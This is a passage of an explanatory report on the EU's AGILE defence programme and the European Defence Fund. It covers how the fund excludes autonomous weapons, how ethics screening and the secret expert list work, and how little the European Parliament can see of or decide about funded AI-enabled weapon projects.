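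The Commission left the exclusion out of its more recent proposal for AGILE, a one-year programme for 2027. AGILE has €115 million for small companies with new defence technology and promises them grants within four months. The European Commission's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), proposed on 25 March, bars money only for products and technologies that international law prohibits (Article 9). The explanatory memorandum's entry under "fundamental rights" is "N/A".

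The governments asked for more exclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 29 May. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States adopt EU Council mandate to negotiate with European Parliament*, the mandate added two kinds of lethal autonomous system to the list of things AGILE may not fund: those that operate outside a responsible human chain of command and control, and those that armies cannot use in accordance with international humanitarian law.

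The Parliament's committees apparently did not prioritise autonomous weapons. The summary of their report, the European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*, covers supply chains, monitoring and an interim review but does not mention these weapons.

The Council's wording is broader than Article 10(6) in one respect. It is not limited to strikes against humans, so it would cover the anti-tank weapon. But its test, a "responsible chain of command", is easier to meet than meaningful human control, because a commander can take responsibility for launching a weapon that then finds its own targets. The phrase resembles the principles that states agreed in Geneva in 2019, and the governments chose it although they had their own formula from 2021. This counts against the idea that the fund's rule has become the standard.

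Negotiators reached a deal on 15 July. The Parliament approved it on 6 October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). The governments formally adopted it within a week of the vote (The Brussels Times, *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms*, 2026).

The Council's mandate was an opening position, so it does not prove that the adopted law contains the exclusion. The agreed text, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026), contains one change that is more favourable to autonomy. Its preamble lists "Unmanned Autonomous Systems" among the cheap technologies that have proved their worth in Ukraine. This phrase is in neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's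 mandate, so negotiators added it during the talks with the Parliament. It does not necessarily refer to weapons, since many such systems only observe or carry supplies.

AGILE has a small budget, but the Commission calls it a possible testbed for parts of the European Competitiveness Fund, which it has proposed for the 2028 to 2034 EU budget. If the Commission's AGILE draft is any guide, the Parliament or the governments may have to ask for an exclusion again.

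## Who checks that funded projects comply, and what can the Parliament see?

The European Commission checks whether projects comply with the European Defence Fund's rules, with help from experts whose names it keeps secret. National governments vote on what the fund pays for. The Parliament wrote the first version of the exclusion, but it has no vote on any project. It receives reports and can ask questions. The results of the ethics checks on individual proposals are not public.

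### From application to funding agreement

The exclusion is an eligibility rule, so a project for a banned weapon should be rejected regardless of its quality. Article 7 of Regulation (EU) 2021/697 adds an ethics procedure for all proposals, including those unrelated to autonomous weapons.

A consortium seeking money for an armed drone that uses AI to recognise vehicles would start by assessing itself. As Turek describes the procedure, applicants first answer general questions on subjects such as stem cells, personal data, the environment and AI. Because the drone uses AI, they must then complete a fuller self-assessment under the Commission's guidelines. They state which of the weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. They must also consider the risks after armies have deployed it.

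If the AI supports human decisions, applicants have to describe how people will keep "meaningful control" over the main parts of each decision. The exclusion uses a similar test, but for weapons that could act without people rather than systems that advise them.

The guidelines also accept several kinds of oversight. Pere Brunet's report for the Barcelona peace research centre Centre Delàs, *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds* (2024), quotes a passage that lists a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command". The last is the loosest, because a commander can decide when to use a system without following each attack. A consortium could apparently give an acceptable answer about a weapon that its operator only watches.

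Commission staff then do a first check of the proposal, and independent experts help to screen those that are shortlisted, according to the *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission ensures* (2023) by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A proposal can receive clearance, conditional clearance or no clearance, and one without clearance goes to a more thorough ethics assessment. The Commission writes any conditions into the funding agreement and must reject a proposal it finds ethically unacceptable.

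These checks all happen before anyone signs the funding agreement. Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council* reports that in December 2018 the Greens and the S&D group tried to let the Commission reject a project it had already approved. The final Article 7 provides only for rejecting proposals. If an approved drone project began to develop into a banned weapon, the Commission would have to notice the change and rely on the terms of the funding agreement.

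### The secret list of experts

The Commission normally publishes the names of the experts who evaluate applications for EU money, but Article 26 of the fund's regulation forbids this for the fund's experts. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that publication would expose experts to outside pressure and reveal who knows what in a sensitive field. Because some topics attract few proposals, people might also work out who had judged which one.

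The member states see the list of experts once a year, and their security agencies vet each expert. The regulation gives the Parliament no similar access. Experts on ethics must have varied backgrounds, including recognised expertise in defence ethics, but the Commission recruits through defence ministries, research institutes, universities and the defence industry, among others. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the experts judging a weapon have worked for arms companies.

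The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* (2024) describes a system for preventing conflicts of interest that depends largely on what experts disclose about themselves. Of the roughly 300 people who had offered their services, 52 declared a possible conflict. Commission officials compared CVs with the lists of applicants and sometimes looked at LinkedIn, but they did not systematically ask about shares or family interests. They had not audited any experts by the time they replied to the inquiry.

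The inquiry team read nine internal notes on conflicts that experts had declared. Only two contained a systematic assessment, but in all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned. In the 2021 round it also moved two ethics reviewers because of conflicts, but undeclared conflicts were the weak point.

The Ombudsman closed the case by suggesting a signed declaration of interests and a standard template for assessing conflicts. The Commission had earlier called its procedures stricter than those in other EU programmes, but it agreed to new measures, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (July 2025). Candidates now have to give details about family members, for example. This should make the experts more trustworthy, but the inquiry did not examine whether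 they had judged any weapon correctly.

### Six assessments and no known rejection

The best public figures on ethics checks are in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), a staff document that accompanied its report to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission received roughly 500 proposals for the calls of 2021 to 2023. Of these, 142 went into ethics screening, which led to six ethics assessments, about 4% of those screened.

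The evaluation also counts 162 funded projects, 20 more than the number of proposals screened, although Article 7 requires screening before any funding agreement. The two figures may cover different groups, since the fund can also award money without a call for proposals. The published totals are not detailed enough to show whether they do.

Özlem Demirel, a member of the Left group, asked the Commission in June 2023 whether it had ever found a project ethically unacceptable. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the fund, answered almost ten months later. In the text that Brunet reprints, Breton said that no proposal given conditional clearance after an ethics assessment had been rejected, because all the applicants had made the required changes. His answer covered only those proposals, so it doesn't strictly rule out the rejection of others, though he mentioned none.

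Even a true figure of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could have several explanations. Governments help to choose the topics, and they are unlikely to ask openly for a weapon that the fund is not allowed to support. Companies can read the exclusion before they apply and avoid proposing such weapons. The checks may also work as intended, by turning a bad proposal into an acceptable one, or the reviewers may be too lenient. Only the reasons behind individual decisions could show which explanation is right.

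A proposal for a banned weapon might also be missing from the ethics figures because it could fail the eligibility check. Between 10% and 15% of proposals each year were ineligible or inadmissible. That share has fallen, which the Commission attributes to applicants understanding the fund better. This suggests that many of the failures were formal mistakes.

### What happens after the signature

In a 2021 answer to the Parliament, reprinted by IEU Monitoring, the Commission promised to monitor whether funded projects complied with their ethical obligations. That requires access to project results, but in the interim evaluation the Commission's project officers describe their lack of such access as a considerable challenge.

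The Commission is partly responsible for this, because it had agreed to security arrangements under which it does not automatically receive project documents and results. As a result, companies have to report twice, first to the member states and then to the Commission. Governments can appoint a project manager to follow the work, but the evaluation found that the manager's tasks were poorly defined and varied between projects. Governments complained that they could not read full proposals, so they did not know what results to expect.

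This is a more serious problem than the secret list of experts. If the Commission can't see a prototype or its test results, it can't easily tell whether an operator has the control that the applicants promised. When only outsiders can't see a check, they may still trust the people who carry it out. The evaluation does not establish how many projects this affects, and officials receive regular reports before they make payments.

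The checks weaken further when a project ends, because companies generally own the results. If a company wants to transfer ownership outside the EU and the associated countries, the Commission must assess the transfer and can recover the funding. Defence commissioner Kubilius said in *Parliamentary question* E-003832/2025 that the test is whether the transfer would harm European security and defence interests or the fund's objectives. The test does not include human control. The regulation also leaves arms exports to the member states.

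Ukrainian forces already use the results of two EDIDP projects in war, according to the main report on the interim evaluation, which the European Commission sent to the Parliament in June 2025. They use iMUGS, a ground vehicle with autonomous functions, to clear mines, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They also use surveillance and threat-recognition software from AI4DEF. Neither use is an autonomous attack, but recognising a threat is an early step in selecting a target, and the EU has little say in what an army connects to the software. No project under the present fund had finished when the Commission wrote the report.

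### The Parliament's powers

The Parliament has no vote on the yearly work programmes or on awards. The Commission adopts both after a vote in a committee of member states. Under Article 34 of the regulation, the Commission can't go ahead if the committee fails to give an opinion, so the governments must actively support each decision. Norway, the European Defence Agency and the EU's diplomatic service also take part in the committee's work, but the Parliament has no seat. Under the EU's general rules on such committees, the Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but this does not block the draft.

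The Greens thought the Parliament had given up too much oversight. In the Greens/EFA statement *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny*, Reinhard Bütikofer called it "scandalous" that the Parliament had refused to supervise spending of more than €13 billion, the amount then planned. The statement accused the majority of waiving scrutiny of the programme's design. Bütikofer welcomed the exclusion as the "only glimmer of hope".

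The case for the arrangement is that armies are the only buyers. The European Commission calls the fund "user-centric". Governments know what their forces lack, and they will have to pay for part of the development and then buy the product. For many development projects, at least two countries must intend to buy the result. A research programme that ignored governments could easily produce weapons nobody wants. A legal argument, which the Commission doesn't make in this context, is that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes states responsible for reviewing the legality of new weapons.

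This is a good reason to let governments choose the topics. It is a weaker reason to keep the Parliament away from the ethics results, since a government that wants a weapon has an interest in seeing it approved. Bütikofer exaggerated, however, because the Parliament kept several powers:

- The Commission must report to it every year on the fund's progress.
- It receives an interim evaluation, which must cover the ethics procedures and the rules on experts, and a final evaluation by the end of 2031.
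- It can block delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, on the fund's indicators and monitoring framework, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them.
- With the Council, it adopts the yearly EU budget, and it later votes on the discharge, its approval of how the Commission spent the money.
- Its members can put written questions to the Commission.

The veto over delegated acts is the firmest of these powers, but it applies only to how the Commission measures the fund's performance. The present indicators cover things like participants, patents and jobs, but not ethics or autonomy. The Parliament could press for an indicator on projects with autonomous functions and threaten to reject a monitoring framework that lacks one, but it could not write the indicator itself. Its power over the budget is much greater but much less precise. Members could cut the fund's money for a year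 over concerns about one drone project, but this would also reduce funding for field hospitals and cyber defence.

The discharge depends on what auditors find. In April 2023, the European Court of Auditors published a special report on the fund's small research forerunner, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research. The European Commission cites the report's recommendation to sign grants faster and its approval of simpler, lump-sum payments, both of which concern efficient spending. In 2025, the Commission's internal review board sent back a draft of the interim evaluation because it wanted staff to assess whether the fund could react quickly enough to events such as the war in Ukraine.

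### One fighter cockpit

The Parliament's remaining option is to ask written questions, and a project called EPIIC is a fair test of what they can achieve. EPIIC received €75 million in the 2021 round to develop cockpit systems for future fighter aircraft, including a virtual assistant. Pilots using these systems would also be responsible for uncrewed aircraft flying alongside them. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to a cockpit, because it is not a weapon, but the cockpit could still determine how much control a pilot has over an armed drone.

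In December 2023 Demirel and Marc Botenga, also of the Left, asked which tasks EPIIC would automate, which would stay under the pilot's direct control, and which AI technologies the project would use. They also asked how pilots could keep track of the legal and ethical side of their actions in a complicated fight. These were the right questions, because a pilot who has to fly a fighter and watch several drones may have only moments to consider each target.

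In an April 2024 answer, which Brunet reprints, Breton said that pilots "always supervise" all the aircraft under their responsibility, but supervising is a weaker form of control than making the decisions. He did not list the automated tasks or name the AI technologies.

Breton disclosed that EPIIC had gone through an ethics assessment, so it is probably one of the six in the interim evaluation. The funding agreement contains recommendations and conditions on ethics, and the Commission monitors how the consortium applies them and whether its AI complies with the EU's general guidelines for trustworthy AI. Breton's answer does not give the conditions, and there is no further public record. A member of the Parliament can learn that reviewers had concerns about EPIIC, but not what the concerns were or whether the consortium has resolved them.

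The answers about other projects suggest that the Commission readily confirms when a project lacks a worrying feature but says much less when the feature is present, perhaps because those details are militarily sensitive. Breton said that EuroHAPS, a set of high-altitude airships and balloons for surveillance, planned no work involving AI, and that the armoured-vehicle project FAMOUS2 would not build new uncrewed vehicles. But when Botenga asked for five technical requirements for the AI in EICACS, a €74.8 million project to connect crewed and uncrewed combat aircraft, the answer described guidance and standards and listed no requirements.

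### The campaigners' case

Brunet wrote the Centre Delàs report with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), which helped gather the evidence. The report examines six projects from the 2021 round that together received about a third of the money. ENAAT argues on its own site, in *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects*, that problems in the forerunner programmes have not improved and may be getting worse. Brunet calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and wants civilian ethics committees, with no ties to the military or the arms industry, to examine all AI in the fund's projects.

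In May 2024 ENAAT asked the Commission for all documents on the ethical and legal review of 101 projects. The Commission treated this as a request for four general documents, said that one was already public and refused to release the other three. ENAAT appealed, and on 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered the release of all three: two guidance notes on humanitarian law and a description of the method. Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references.

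The complaint about secrecy is well founded. The regulation tells the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", and publishing a few totals every several years hardly meets that standard. The complaint about box-ticking is harder to judge. Turek's account shows that applicants have to explain their design in some detail, and the six further assessments suggest that reviewers do not approve everything immediately. But ENAAT has not seen the completed forms, so it can't show that they lack substance, and the Commission has not published any that would show otherwise.

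Before the report appeared, Breton said on the Commission's behalf that it screens proposals systematically, uses independent ethics experts and ensures that projects comply with international law. ENAAT does not dispute the procedure but wants proof that it works.

Appeals to the Ombudsman have not produced that proof either. In an earlier case, the Commission refused to disclose how it had checked that EDIDP projects complied with international law, citing military and commercial interests. In *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*, the European Ombudsman found this reasonable after inspecting a sample of the documents. An Italian journalist who wanted technical descriptions of projects from the forerunner programmes lost a similar case. The Ombudsman did urge the Commission to make the new fund's ethics assessments as transparent as it could. The Commission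 could do this by publishing the ethics conditions with the technical details removed, which would tell the Parliament much more than it knows now.

### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

Regulation (EU) 2025/2653, adopted in December 2025, did not change the exclusion, the ethics procedure or the reporting duties. The amended text of the fund's regulation has a new article on combining the fund with other EU money and a revised article on disruptive technologies. It also opens the fund to Ukraine, whose companies could previously join research projects only as unfunded partners.

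The last change may matter most for the exclusion, because jamming at the front gives Ukrainian drone makers a particular reason to build autonomy into their drones. Their proposals will go through the same self-assessment and screening as everyone else's, but reviewers will probably face more difficult cases. The amended text predates the defence "Omnibus V" laws, which the Parliament approved in September 2026, so it does not show whether those laws changed the checks.
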